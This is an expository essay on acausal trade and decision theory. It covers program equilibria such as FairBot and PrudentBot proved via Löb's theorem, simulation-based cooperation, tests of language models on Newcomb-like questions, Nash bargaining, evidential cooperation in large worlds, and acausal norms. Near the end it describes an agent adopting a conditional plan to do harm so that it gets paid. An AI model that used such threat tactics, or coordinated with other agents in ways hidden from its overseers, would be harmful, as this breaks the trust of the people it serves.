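An evidential trader does not have to decide what counts as the same algorithm or suppose anything impossible. It only needs to estimate how responsive the other side is. For this reason, *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma* recommends basing updateless decision theory on conditional probabilities. Agents that approximate the theory in different ways can still cooperate if their choices are correlated closely enough.

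The essay *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* argues that FDT's defenders can't simply adopt this solution. If they replace dependence between algorithms with correlation, FDT becomes updateless EDT and implies that people shouldn't smoke in the smoking lesion problem, the conclusion they wanted to avoid. Counting only correlations with other algorithms doesn't prevent this. Suppose an algorithm checks people for the lesion and makes those who have it less healthy and more likely to smoke. Not smoking is then evidence about what that algorithm did, so the revised theory still implies that people shouldn't smoke.

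Defenders of EDT often reply that the lesion works by producing an urge to smoke. Someone who has noticed the urge already has evidence of the lesion, and smoking adds nothing to it. The same reply is a problem for acausal trade. A payer that has examined its own reasoning and expects to pay has already learned most of what it could learn from its choice about similar agents. The better it understands itself, the less responsive the actor may seem to its choice.

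Differences in role also weaken the correlation, and *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma* accepts that they create extra difficulties for evidential agents as well. Agents that developed from different starting principles may be even less alike. Still, trade with an exactly indifferent actor can work when the correlation is fairly weak. Suppose the payer and the actor both have a responsiveness of r, and the actor uses up 0.1 staples working out what the payer will do. The actor needs a payment above 0.1/r staples, and the payer will give less than 3r. Both would accept some price when r is above about 0.18, compared with 0.58 when the actor slightly liked green and modelling used nothing. But nobody knows whether two agents with different goals and no contact would reach even the lower figure. An evidential theorist would normally find out by observing similar agents, but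 nobody can observe both sides of such a deal.

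## Whether one agent's choice can depend on another's: proofs and experiments

If two agents are programs that can read each other's code, it is possible to prove what they will do. Researchers have studied such games since the 1980s. In a prisoner's dilemma of this kind, each player submits a program that receives the other program's source code and returns "cooperate" or "defect". *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses a version where each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0.

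The simplest cooperative program compares the two source codes, cooperates if they are identical and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both get 3. Neither can do better by submitting something else, because the other program would then defect and leave the deviator with at most 1. R. Preston McAfee found this solution in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" and proved that programs of this type can sustain any payoffs the players could reach by choosing independently, as long as each player gets at least the payoff the others could hold it down to (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, 2024).

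The weakness is that both programs must have identical code. Two versions that differ only in a variable name defect against each other. Clippy and Stapley couldn't use this method, since one program refers to paperclips where the other refers to staples.

### Cooperating on the strength of a proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a more flexible program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Programs can be encoded as numbers, so a claim about what a program does can be written as a claim about arithmetic. If the axioms prove only truths, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

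Vladimir Slepnev showed in an unpublished draft that two FairBots cooperate with each other. This is less obvious because each waits for a proof about the other, so it seems they might both defect instead. The proof uses a result from logic called Löb's theorem. If the axioms prove "if C is provable, then C is true" for some statement C, then by this theorem they also prove C.

Let C be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If C is provable, each FairBot can find a proof that the other cooperates, so each cooperates and C is true. This implication can itself be proved from the axioms and the code of the two programs. By Löb's theorem, C is provable, so the FairBots find the proof and cooperate.

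The theorem can look like a trick. Its proof, applied to the FairBots, has four steps, which Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) set out in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*:

1. Construct a sentence Ψ that amounts to "if Ψ is provable, both programs cooperate". Arithmetic allows sentences that refer to themselves in this way.
2. Suppose Ψ is provable. The axioms can then also prove that it is provable, because checking a proof is mechanical. Combining this with what Ψ says gives a proof that both programs cooperate.
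3. The programs cooperate if they find such a proof. So if Ψ is provable, both cooperate. But that is exactly what Ψ says, so we have just proved Ψ.
4. Since Ψ is provable, both programs cooperate.

The programs don't need to have the same code. They can be written in different programming languages and even use different axioms, as long as both sets of axioms can prove everything in some common core where Löb's theorem holds.

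FairBot's one flaw as a bargainer is that it cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates whatever its opponent does. FairBot proves that CooperateBot will cooperate, so it cooperates too and gets 3, when it could have got 4 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues think this matters because many things that aren't really making a choice can look like cooperators. For example, someone with a cold could stay at home or go out and infect their friends, and the virus could in theory mutate and put them in hospital, though it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a prisoner's dilemma in which the virus always cooperates, yet nobody would feel obliged to repay it by spreading it.

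PrudentBot avoids the flaw by cooperating only if it can prove both that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. CooperateBot fails the second condition, so PrudentBot defects against it. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with another PrudentBot because each meets both conditions.

The second proof needs slightly stronger axioms than the first. FairBot defects against DefectBot because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. But if Peano arithmetic were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including that DefectBot cooperates. Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so PrudentBot has to assume that consistency for the second test.

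PrudentBot also has to consider how its opponent treats a third program that isn't in the game. Barasz and colleagues proved that if a program of this type looks only at how its opponent treats it, and provably cooperates with FairBot, it must also cooperate with CooperateBot. FairBot and CooperateBot both cooperate with it, and they differ only in how they treat a program that won't cooperate in return.

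No program does best against every opponent. Someone could write an opponent that cooperates with every program except PrudentBot, or one like TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues also describe a series of increasingly cautious FairBots. Any program of the type they study that defects against DefectBot will fail to reach mutual cooperation with the later FairBots in the series.

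### When computing power is limited

FairBot as described searches an endless list of possible proofs, so it isn't a real program. In 2019 Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. With two colleagues, he later applied it to a program that searches every text of up to k characters for a proof that its opponent will cooperate. The program cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. When k is large enough, two such programs cooperate with each other.

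Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members what the programs would do, giving them about five minutes to discuss it in small groups. About 95% guessed, wrongly, that the search would end without a proof and the programs would defect. Many imagined that each program would have to prove that the other proves that the first proves something, and so on forever. The self-referring sentence Ψ avoids that regress.

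Two programs defect against each other if each cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. This result is also counterintuitive, because the rule seems friendlier. The argument is the same as before with the moves reversed: a proof of defection would cause defection, so by the bounded version of Löb's theorem there is such a proof. A payer and an actor that both followed this rule would therefore fail to make the deal.

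The results don't require certainty about what the other program will do. In one variant, a program cooperates with probability q if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. When two such programs meet, the probability that both cooperate is at least 2q − 1, which is 0.8 if q is 0.9.

Critch and colleagues think the results also apply to agents that don't use formal logic. The agents need a language that can describe numbers and computations, a way to derive some beliefs from others, and a way to represent those derivations and the resources they require. A generally intelligent agent would probably have all of these.

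Finding the proofs may be harder. A program that tries every text in alphabetical order needs exponentially more time as the proof gets longer. Critch and colleagues point out that a program could try the right proof first and finish in a fraction of a second, but they left open whether two somewhat different programs could do this on an ordinary computer. In *Acausal normalcy*, Critch recommends such proofs as a model of acausal trade. A reviewer objects that searching for proofs is intractable and that nobody knows a natural way to extend the argument far beyond FairBots in a prisoner's dilemma.

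Barasz and colleagues wrote in 2014 that readers could construct finite versions of all their programs, including PrudentBot. But in 2022 Critch and colleagues listed a version of PrudentBot with limited computing power as an open problem, because the existing theorems did not clearly cover its second test.

### Running the other program

An agent may also be unable to prove anything useful about its opponent. If the opponent is a large neural network, for example, the agent may have its code but not understand it. But the agent could still run the code.

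Oesterheld (2019), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids the endless nesting of simulations that led Critch to prefer proofs. His program cooperates outright with some small probability ε, and otherwise runs its opponent and copies the result. If both players use this program, each run may start another run inside it, but every run has a chance ε of stopping the chain. With ε at 0.1, there are nine nested runs on average. The last run cooperates and each of the others copies it, so both players cooperate. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move.

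With the payoffs above, an opponent that always defects gets 4 with probability ε and otherwise 1, or 1 + 3ε on average. It would get 3 by cooperating, so the program discourages defection if ε is at most 2/3.

Oesterheld also showed that the simulating program cooperates with FairBot and with a slightly modified PrudentBot. This is encouraging for agents that have never met, since they don't have to settle on the same method. The exception is the program that cooperates only with exact copies, which defects against all the others.

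Games with three or more players are harder. If each program in a three-player game simulates both of the others, each simulation starts nearly two more on average, so the number grows exponentially. Simulating only one opponent, chosen at random, doesn't always work. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, a defector ends up worse off only if both other players punish it, and one of them can do so only by defecting too. A simulated defection therefore doesn't show whether the opponent is cheating or punishing another player.

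Their solution gives all the programs the same random numbers, which limit how deep the simulations go and give each program access to the whole sequence of moves. Simulating programs can then sustain nearly all the outcomes that Tennenholtz's programs could. Without shared random numbers, this provably fails in some games. It still works when utilities are additively separable (a sum of separate contributions from each player), which is often the case when distant agents care about totals.

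### Paid abstention as a pair of programs

These results apply directly to the paint example. The payer's program makes 2 staples if it can prove that the actor leaves its batch plain, and otherwise makes none. The actor's program leaves the batch plain if it can prove that the payer makes the staples, and otherwise paints. Write A for "the actor abstains", P for "the payer pays" and □ for "it is provable that". The two programs then follow these rules:

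□A → P

□P → A

Suppose that "A and P" is provable. Then A and P are each provable separately, both rules apply, and the payer pays and the actor abstains. So the axioms prove

□(A and P) → (A and P),

and by Löb's theorem they prove "A and P". The payer makes the staples and the batch stays plain.

This is the proof that Barasz and colleagues give for two separately written FairBots, except that "cooperate" now means something different for each program. The proof doesn't use the payoffs, so the actor's indifference doesn't affect it. It also avoids part of the case against subjunctive dependence. The two programs are different functions, and each searches for a proof of what the other will actually do, without having to suppose that a fixed computation came out differently.

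The payoffs do affect whether the agents would want to run these programs. A payer that switched to never paying would lose 3 paperclips instead of 2, because the actor would then paint. An actor that switched to always painting would lose its 2 staples. But an actor that switched to always abstaining would lose nothing, because the payer could still prove that the batch would stay plain, and so would still pay.

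The payer can add PrudentBot's second test to avoid paying for abstention it would get for free. The payer then also requires a proof that the actor would paint if it faced a program that never pays. The original actor passes because it can't prove that such a program pays, so it would paint. That proof doesn't depend on what the real payer does, so the argument from Löb's theorem still holds. An actor that always abstains fails the test and gets nothing. The payer loses nothing by refusing to pay that actor, because the batch stays plain anyway.

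| Actor's program | Result if the payer requires only proof of abstention | Result if it also requires proof that the actor paints when unpaid |
|---|---|---|
| Always paints | Actor 0, payer −3 | Actor 0, payer −3 |
| Always abstains | Actor +2, payer −2 | Actor 0, payer 0 |
| Abstains if it can prove payment | Actor +2, payer −2 | Actor +2, payer −2 |

The second test also explains the limit of 3d staples in terms of code. Oesterheld's modified PrudentBot requires proof that its opponent would defect against DefectBot with at least some probability θ. A payer offering t staples should set θ just above t/3. If it offers 2 staples, it should pay only an actor that provably paints more than two-thirds of the time when unpaid.

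A simulating payer has to be more careful. It could test the actor against a program that never pays, and refuse to pay if the actor abstains in that trial. But a simulating actor sometimes abstains outright, and if this causes a refusal in one nested run, all the runs above it copy the refusal. If both sides act outright 1% of the time, a single trial per run lowers the payment rate to about two-thirds. If the payer refuses only when the actor abstains in both of two trials, the rate goes back up to about 99.5%. AXRP's episode 49 (2026), a podcast interview with Oesterheld, also discusses the problem of simulating programs that cooperate with unconditional cooperators.

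The second test also gives an indifferent actor a reason to pick code that paints when it isn't paid, if the actor can choose its own code. This reason is like that of Coase's cattle-raiser.

### What distant agents lack

The proof assumes that each agent can read the other's code and trust that the other actually runs it. Distant agents can't do this. The payer can prove what an imagined actor would do, but it must then estimate how likely the real actor is to run a similar program. If no other kind of actor responds to the payer's choice, the actor's responsiveness can't exceed that probability. A payer offering 2 staples would have to be more than two-thirds confident that the actor runs suitable code, while one offering 0.3 staples would have to be only a little over 10% confident.

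Critch and colleagues suggest that agents who understand each other only imperfectly might still cooperate, and cite their result about programs that cooperate with probability q. That result doesn't cover imperfect understanding, because each program can read all of the other's code, even though both act partly at random.

Simulation has the same requirement, and the program must also be unable to tell whether it is in a simulation. A program that could tell would give up its paperclips when the actor was simulating it and keep them when the choice was real.

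A shared proof system may be less of an obstacle, since distant civilisations could discover arithmetic independently. But if the two programs refer to different terms of trade, both proof searches fail. Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that when a game has more than one cooperative outcome, programs like theirs turn it into a bargaining problem but don't provide a way to solve it.

Causal decision theorists can accept all of these theorems. A player who submits a program affects what the opponent does, because the opponent reads it, so a CDT agent would submit FairBot. Distant agents don't submit programs to each other. The theorems show that two programs with different goals can be linked through what each can prove about the other, but they don't show that an agent ought to follow such a program when its choice affects nobody who has read it. Even for agents that can exchange code, Barasz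 and colleagues said that their results didn't yet imply that intelligent, rational agents would cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. They said they had shown a better approach to decision theory to be possible, though not practical.

Critch and colleagues reply that standard game theory also assumes some transparency. In a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only its own strategy, the players must somehow know which strategies the others will use. If they can learn this, they could perhaps also reveal their code and do better. This argument is good for many games but weak for a prisoner's dilemma, where a player does better by defecting whatever the other player does.

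### Questions for language models

In 2024 Oesterheld and four colleagues published *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems* and tested language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and other developers on it. Some questions had answers that all decision theorists would accept, while others covered points on which they disagree. The models expressed considerably different views, but those that did better on the undisputed questions tended to favour EDT. Each model's views were also fairly consistent across different types of question.

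Newer models may answer differently, and even a consistent answer is limited evidence about trade. A model that says it would cooperate with a copy of itself is stating an opinion, perhaps one learned from philosophical literature in its training data. Trade requires each agent's choice to depend on the other's, and an experimenter would have to run both sides many times to measure that. Even then, a correlation would be enough reason to trade only for an EDT agent. Two copies of a model could behave alike because they share their training, without either copy's choice depending on the other's, much as the lesion causes both smoking and cancer.

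Cooper and colleagues mention a setting closer to the proofs, where the "programs" are prompts that people write and language models interpret. An experimenter could prompt one model to maximise paperclips and another to maximise staples, and let each read both prompts. The models could then simulate each other, although proving anything about them would be difficult. If they kept a deal, it would be evidence that agents can cooperate despite being told to pursue different goals. But if both were copies of one model, they would share nearly everything except their instructions, including how they reason. An agent considering an acausal trade can't assume it has that much in common with a distant partner.

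## How a deal is priced and how far goals can be merged

Two programs that read each other's code can keep a deal, but only if both refer to the same price. When the actor slightly likes green staples, any price between 1 and 3 staples suits both sides, so they need a way to choose one.

The best-known method is the Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash published in 1950. It starts from the disagreement point, the outcome if there is no deal, and measures how much each side would gain over it. The solution is the outcome where the product of these gains is largest.

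Without a deal, the actor paints and gets 1, and the payer gets −3. With a deal at price x, the actor gets x and the payer gets −x. Their gains are x − 1 and 3 − x, so the agents look for the price that maximises

(x − 1)(3 − x).

The answer is 2 staples, which leaves each side 1 better off.

Now suppose the actor is indifferent to green and would paint with probability d if nobody paid it. Without a deal, the actor gets 0 and the payer expects −3d. The product of the gains is x(3d − x), which is largest when x = 1.5d.

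| Actor | What it does without a deal | Lowest price it could accept | Most the payer would give | Nash price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains 1 from painting | Paints | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Indifferent | Paints | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Indifferent | Tosses a coin | 0 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Indifferent | Abstains | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A hundredth of a staple, which seemed enough to buy an indifferent actor's abstention, is close to the lowest price the actor could accept. If the actor was certain to paint without a deal, the Nash price is 150 times as high. Indifference makes the deal "almost free" only in that the lowest acceptable price is almost zero. The disagreement point determines the rest of the price, so it matters whether an actor may choose its own disagreement point.

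A tiny preference can therefore change the price a lot. The Nash price is 1.505 for an actor that gains 0.01 staples' worth of value from painting, and 0 for one that loses 0.01.

Nash's solution treats the two sides alike. A more general version raises each side's gain to a power that represents its bargaining strength. If the powers are α for the actor and 1 − α for the payer, the price becomes 3dα. An actor that was certain to paint would sell for a hundredth of a staple only if α were 1/300, and indifference does not make an agent's bargaining strength that low.

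### Why distant agents might choose the same price

Distant agents cannot haggle, so each has to guess which method the other will use. Treutlein thinks the Nash solution could be a Schelling point, an option that people choose because they expect others to choose it too. One reason is that it follows from a short list of conditions:

- Nobody ends up worse off than at the disagreement point.
- No other outcome would make one side better off without making another worse off.
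- The units don't matter. Counting the payer's losses in tenths of a paperclip multiplies every product by ten and leaves the best price where it was.
- Swapping the agents' labels swaps their results and changes nothing else.
- Removing options that the agents would not have chosen leaves their choice the same.

The condition about units helps agents like Clippy and Stapley, who had no exchange rate between paperclips and staples. The last condition is more controversial, and a rival method, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, drops it. It gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Suppose the payer has only enough metal for 2 staples, and the indifferent actor would certainly paint. The actor could gain at most 2 and the payer at most 3, so the price is 1.2 staples, which gives each side 60% of its maximum. The Nash price is still 1.5 staples.

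Treutlein prefers the Nash solution partly because of how it treats goals that several agents share. Suppose three agents divide a surplus of 1, and two of them have the same goal. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives half the surplus to the shared goal, while the Nash solution gives it two-thirds.

Models of haggling also support the Nash solution. In one, two sides take turns making offers, and each refusal carries some chance that the talks collapse. As that chance approaches zero, the outcome approaches Nash's. Treutlein hopes that results like this carry over to agents who cannot talk. He also found more than ten times as many papers on the Nash solution as on its rival, though he allows that Nash's fame and the earlier publication date may explain some of the difference. How often economists on one planet mention a method is weak evidence of what distant agents would choose. If the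 payer settles on 1.2 staples while the actor holds out for 1.5, they may lose a deal that would have benefited both at either amount.

### Ten civilisations and one compromise

In a large universe, no civilisation could work out separate terms with every other one. They might instead all adopt a policy that serves everyone's goals fairly well. The Babyeater's dilemma, a thought experiment named after fictional aliens who eat their own children, gives a numerical example. Ten civilisations each have a different goal, and each cares about what happens everywhere, even in places it will never see. A civilisation that pursues its own goal produces 10 units of value by its own standard and 1 unit by each of the others' standards. A civilisation that follows a compromise policy produces 3 units by each of the ten standards.

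If every civilisation pursues its own goal, each scores 10 + 9 × 1 = 19. If all ten adopt the compromise, each scores 10 × 3 = 30. But one that pursues its own goal while the other nine compromise scores 10 + 9 × 3 = 37. Whatever the others do, a civilisation scores 7 less by adopting the compromise, so this is a ten-player prisoner's dilemma.

Each other civilisation that switches to the compromise adds 2 units by the first civilisation's standard. If each of the other nine has responsiveness r, the first gains by compromising when 18r > 7, or when r is above about 0.39.

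The compromise can benefit the civilisations that adopt it even if others don't. If five adopt it, they score 20 each, compared with 19 without it, and the five that stay out score 29 each. A civilisation that could count on five others to compromise would therefore rather stay out, unless its own choice affected what it should expect from them.

These figures assume that a single policy is worth 3 by every standard. With ten goals, the compromise has to be worth more than 1.9 by each standard to beat each civilisation pursuing only its own goal. With a thousand equally common goals, it has to be worth only a little more than 1, but it may be much harder to find a policy that serves a thousand different goals at all. If two of the goals are exact opposites, no such policy exists, because anything worth 3 to one civilisation is worth −3 to the other.

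*Moral public goods are a big deal*, from the research organisation Forethought, describes a similar gain among people who share some of their values. In its example, each person can spend resources on simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or on a good called consensium, which everyone values. Each person gets 1 unit of utility if everyone funds their own simulations and 1,000 if everyone funds consensium. The gain requires people to have both shared and individual goals, and Forethought is unsure that they will.

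### Cooperation in a large universe

The ten civilisations know one another's goals, which real ones would not. Oesterheld's 2017 proposal for cooperation across the universe, now called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), has to work without that knowledge. Under ECL, someone who cares about distant events has a reason to promote the goals of agents who reason as she does, because doing so is evidence that they are promoting hers.

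ECL could change what altruists do. For example, someone who campaigns for her own moral views gets evidence that people elsewhere are campaigning for theirs, and the campaigns may cancel out.

Treutlein (2023) models ECL as a bargaining problem. Each player is a civilisation whose type consists of its values and capabilities. The players don't know one another's types, but they all start from the same probabilities and update on their own type. Treutlein also assumes that the number of players is finite, that they can commit to a policy once and for all, and that the value each receives is a sum of separate contributions. He considers the shared starting probabilities unrealistic, at least for humans.

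With n players, the expected utility of a player of type t is

EU(t) = u(t, t) + (n − 1) × Σ p(t′ | t) × u(t′, t).

Here u(t′, t) is the value that a player of type t′ produces for type t, and p(t′ | t) is the probability that a player of type t assigns to any other player being of type t′. The sum runs over all types, including t itself. When n is large, the first term hardly matters, because what a civilisation does for itself is tiny compared with what all the others do. A player's main loss from compromising comes from the other players of its type, who also compromise and so produce less value for that type.

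In the Babyeater's dilemma, suppose one of a vast number of civilisations believes that a fraction s of the others share its goal. If everyone pursues its own goal, the average civilisation produces 10s + (1 − s) units by the first civilisation's standard. If everyone compromises, the average is 3. The compromise is better when s is below 2/9, so a civilisation should not compromise if it thinks more than about 22% of the others share its goal.

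Treutlein also asks which outcomes could be stable among players who treat their own choices as evidence about what the others will choose. He adapts the dependency equilibrium from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. In such an equilibrium, the players share beliefs about how their actions are correlated, and given those beliefs, nobody can expect to do better by acting differently. Treutlein proves that an outcome is a dependency equilibrium if every player does at least as well in it as when all pursue their own goals. In the proof, he constructs beliefs under which a player who departs from the agreed outcome should expect the others to go back to pursuing their own goals.

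The Nash solution passes this test, but so do many other outcomes. In the ten-civilisation case, the test allows full compromise, no compromise, and compromise by only five civilisations. In the paint example, it allows every price from 1 to 3 staples. The theorem shows that beliefs which support cooperation can be consistent, but Treutlein leaves open whether distant agents have those beliefs.

### Merging goals into one sum

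Agents that decide to serve each other's goals must also decide how much each goal counts. The simplest method is for everyone to maximise a weighted sum of all their utilities. A theorem that goes back to the economist John Harsanyi supports this method. If a compromise never ranks option A below option B when B is no better than A for anyone, it must be equivalent to a weighted sum.

All the agents also have to use the same weights. In Treutlein's example of Alice and Bob, Bob's goal became harder to advance in a region as more progress was made on it there. The two agents reach the deal that gives Alice 11 and Bob 4 when both give Bob's goal twice the weight of Alice's.

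Now suppose Alice weights the two goals equally, while Bob gives his own goal three times the weight of hers. Alice produces 1 unit of value for Bob and he produces 3 for himself, so he still gets 4. But Bob used far more of the resource to produce his last unit than Alice would have needed. Alice gets only 10, the same as with no deal. Treutlein proves that when the agents' options vary smoothly, using different weights always wastes some of the possible gain.

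Agreeing on the weights is harder. Oesterheld suggested scaling the utility functions so that they all vary equally across the possible outcomes, and then adding them. Under strong assumptions about how little anyone knows in advance, this gives every agent the same chance of changing which option wins. However, Treutlein describes a case in which it makes one agent worse off. The first of two players can give up 1 unit to produce 3 for the second, but the second cannot help the first. Their utilities vary equally, so they get equal weight in the sum, and the first player has to give up its unit for nothing, which a rational agent would not agree to do.

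The paint example has the same difficulty. If a staple to the actor that likes green slightly counts the same as a paperclip to the payer, abstention raises the sum, because the payer avoids a loss of 3 and the actor loses only 1. But the sum is the same at every price, because each staple the actor gains takes one paperclip from the payer. If a paperclip counted for slightly more than a staple, the sum would be highest when the payer made no staples, and the actor would then lose by abstaining.

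Treutlein therefore recommends first choosing the outcome, using a method that starts from the disagreement point, and then working out the weights. For Alice and Bob, the Nash solution gives her about 11.3 and him about 3.85, which corresponds to weighting his goal about 1.9 times as much as hers.

Even then, some of the agents may prefer a smaller group. In another of Treutlein's examples, three agents get 3 each without a deal. Two of them are good at helping each other and could get 5 each by cooperating as a pair. They could also help the third, but it can do little for them in return. The Nash solution for all three gives the pair about 4.33 each and the third agent about 5.67, so the two would do better cooperating only with each other.

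When utilities are sums of separate contributions, there is always some outcome that no group of agents has reason to leave, as long as the agents outside the group don't make threats. But some agents may be worse off in that outcome than if nobody had cooperated. Treutlein imagines two agents whose separate projects also benefit a third. Each of the two gets 5 from its own project, and the third gets 15. If the two switch to a goal they share, they get 8 each and the third gets 5. They have no reason to accept less than 8, and no outcome gives them 8 each and the third 15. Treutlein takes this as a strong argument against using "everyone pursues its own goal" as the disagreement point.

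### Fewer partners and smaller contributions

Doubt about whether the other agents exist also reduces the gains, through the double decrease. The partner is less likely to exist, and if it does exist, it gives less because it has the same doubts. In Armstrong's example, two agents each gained a net ½ when both certainly existed, and 1/8 when each gave the other a 50% chance of existing. At 10%, each would gain only 1/200. The effect also works in reverse, since each member of a growing network has reason to give more.

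The severity of the effect depends on how quickly returns to resources diminish. In Treutlein's model, two types start out equally common, but each may think the other is rarer than its own. His formulas give the following gains, as percentages of what each type could achieve alone. The logarithmic column assumes a billion units of resources.

| Probability that another agent is of the other type | Gain if value grows with the square root of resources | Gain if value grows with their logarithm |
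|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 93% |
| 25% | 5.4% | 30% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 9.4% |

With logarithmic returns, a small share of a large amount of resources is worth nearly as much as the whole, so agents lose little by giving some to a partner they doubt exists. But with square-root returns, a trader who assigns the other type a 10% probability has almost nothing to gain from trading.

Some agents will also refuse to join a network unless they see an actual gain for themselves. Armstrong expects this to make the double decrease worse. Agents with different ideas of fairness may fail to agree, and each failure makes the network smaller.

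### Deals made before anyone exists

The double decrease would disappear if agents could settle their terms before knowing which of them would exist. Armstrong imagines representatives of every possible goal negotiating before the universe begins. They would weight each goal by the probability that an agent with that goal comes to exist. If two agents were equally likely, their goals would have equal weight, and whichever agent existed would help the other's goal until adding one more unit to it took a full unit from its own.

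Under such a deal, an agent has to honour values that perhaps nobody holds. Clippy might make staples for a Stapley that never existed. With Armstrong's figures, each agent that exists would give up ½ to raise the other's utility by 1. If each has an independent 50% chance of existing, the deal is worth 1/4 to each representative, compared with 3/16 for the ordinary trade. But an agent that already exists gives up ½ and expects ½ in return, so it gains nothing, whereas it would expect to gain 1/8 from the ordinary trade. If its partner had only a 10% chance of existing, it would expect to lose 0.4.

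For this reason, Armstrong thinks an existing agent should not honour the deal. He accepts that an agent that thinks ahead will often commit to paying in cases like Dai's coin toss, because the commitment is profitable before the toss. But no agent can commit to anything before it exists, and it knows what it wants from its first moment. He compares the deal to insurance that always arrives too late. If Omega told someone that she'd had an even chance of being born with completely different values, she would gain nothing by starting to serve those values.

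Armstrong allows some exceptions. An agent might be unsure whether it is a simulation that someone is running to negotiate before the real agent exists. A large network of agents might enforce such deals. Or worlds in which the agent never existed might be real, and the agent might care about what happens there. Armstrong treats this last case as ordinary acausal trade, since those worlds are just more places the agent cannot reach.

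The dispute is over whether an agent's own values count as something it has observed. If an updateless agent's values are an observation, like the result of the coin toss, it should choose as though it might have had other values, and the deal binds it. If its values are instead the standard by which it judges policies, it has no earlier point of view from which to accept the deal. Treutlein's players update on their own type, so in practice they would side with Armstrong. But Treutlein chose this to model players with different beliefs, and he does not claim to have settled the question.

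### Shared norms instead of separate deals

Critch, whose proofs about cooperating programs came up earlier, thinks one-to-one trades are the wrong place to start. In *Acausal normalcy*, he proposes that a civilisation should work out what distant civilisations as a whole would value or tolerate, and act on that. Many of them would then have a reason to reward it. Civilisations could also agree on norms against harming one another, and refuse to trade with agents that break them.

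Critch thinks norms about respecting boundaries are good candidates. A boundary is anything that partly separates the inside of something from the outside, such as a cell membrane, a garden fence or a national border. Respecting a boundary means crossing it only with the consent of whoever is inside. On a cosmic scale, a civilisation would need consent before filling another's surroundings with copies of itself. Critch expects such norms to be popular because living things need boundaries to exist. He also expects few norms that forbid a species to survive, because most existing species want to survive and would not agree to them.

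A norm could also remove the need for a price. If indifferent agents generally broke ties in favour of agents that did care, an indifferent actor would leave its batch plain without a deal. The Nash price would be zero, and the payer would get what it wanted without making any staples. An actor that liked green even slightly would need another reason to comply, such as the prospect of a reward from others.

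Agents could find these norms by reasoning, without simulating anyone. Critch offers Payor's Lemma as a model. Let x be the statement that civilisations uphold a certain norm. Suppose they uphold it whenever they can prove that a proof of x would be enough to make x true. A six-line proof then shows that they uphold it. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Acausal normalcy* asked whether this was just ECL again. Both proposals work without simulations, but Critch relies on norms that are easy to identify, while Treutlein's players have to estimate everyone's values and combine them with the right weights.

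A reviewer of *Acausal normalcy* doubts that human moral philosophy is a good guide to acausal norms. For example, most civilisations might hate logarithmic spirals for a reason nobody on Earth has thought of, and humans would then be unaware of the norm against them. The reviewer also doubts that boundaries are central, because Critch has offered little compelling mathematics for this.

Powerful agents may have little reason to follow the norms, because an agent that nobody can threaten gains less from general restraint. It is also unclear whom the norms would protect. Civilisations might not consider humans advanced enough to qualify, or might see them as legitimate targets because of what humans do to animals. Critch himself doubts that AI systems would discover the norms and follow them automatically.

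A 2026 essay, *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, makes the search for norms more precise by treating it as a coordination game. Each participant gets the same moral question and tries to give the answer that a very diverse population of intelligent beings would converge on. Participants can rely only on what they all know, such as the pressures that any successful civilisation must have survived.

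The answer may depend on who words the question. A commenter on *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* imagines a civilisation that is happy to steal from outsiders. Its members might agree that most beings would answer "stealing is bad", but think the question combines two questions that should be asked separately. They would then expect agreement that stealing from one's own group is bad and that stealing from outsiders is good. The payer and the actor could disagree in the same way, with the payer asking whether it is wrong to make something that others hate and the actor asking whether it is wrong to paint one's own staples.

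## Whether an offer to abstain is a trade or a threat

An actor that doesn't care about green can raise its price without giving anything up. Suppose that if payment were impossible, it would toss a coin to decide whether to paint each batch, so its true default is to paint half the time. The Nash price for leaving the batch plain is then 0.75 staples. If the actor instead adopts a rule of always painting unless paid, the payer stands to lose 3 paperclips rather than an expected 1.5, and the price doubles to 1.5 staples. An actor that would never have painted gains more from the same rule, since its price rises from zero to 1.5 staples.

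Coase's cattle-raiser could try something similar by enlarging his herd, but he would have to feed the extra steers and would be stuck with them if the farmer refused to pay. The indifferent actor risks nothing, because if the other agent refuses, the actor ends up with a green batch, which it likes exactly as much as a plain one.

PrudentBot's second test strengthens this incentive, because a payer that uses it pays only actors that would paint if unpaid. If an actor switches for this reason, its offer to abstain is a threat, because it adopted a conditional plan to do harm in order to be paid.

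### Where to draw the line

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind the work on FairBot, suggested in a LessWrong discussion that you can tell a trade from a threat by asking whether you would be better or worse off if other people expected you to pay. This expectation helps a shopper, because it leads traders to bring her goods, but it hurts a victim of extortion, because it leads extorters to threaten him.

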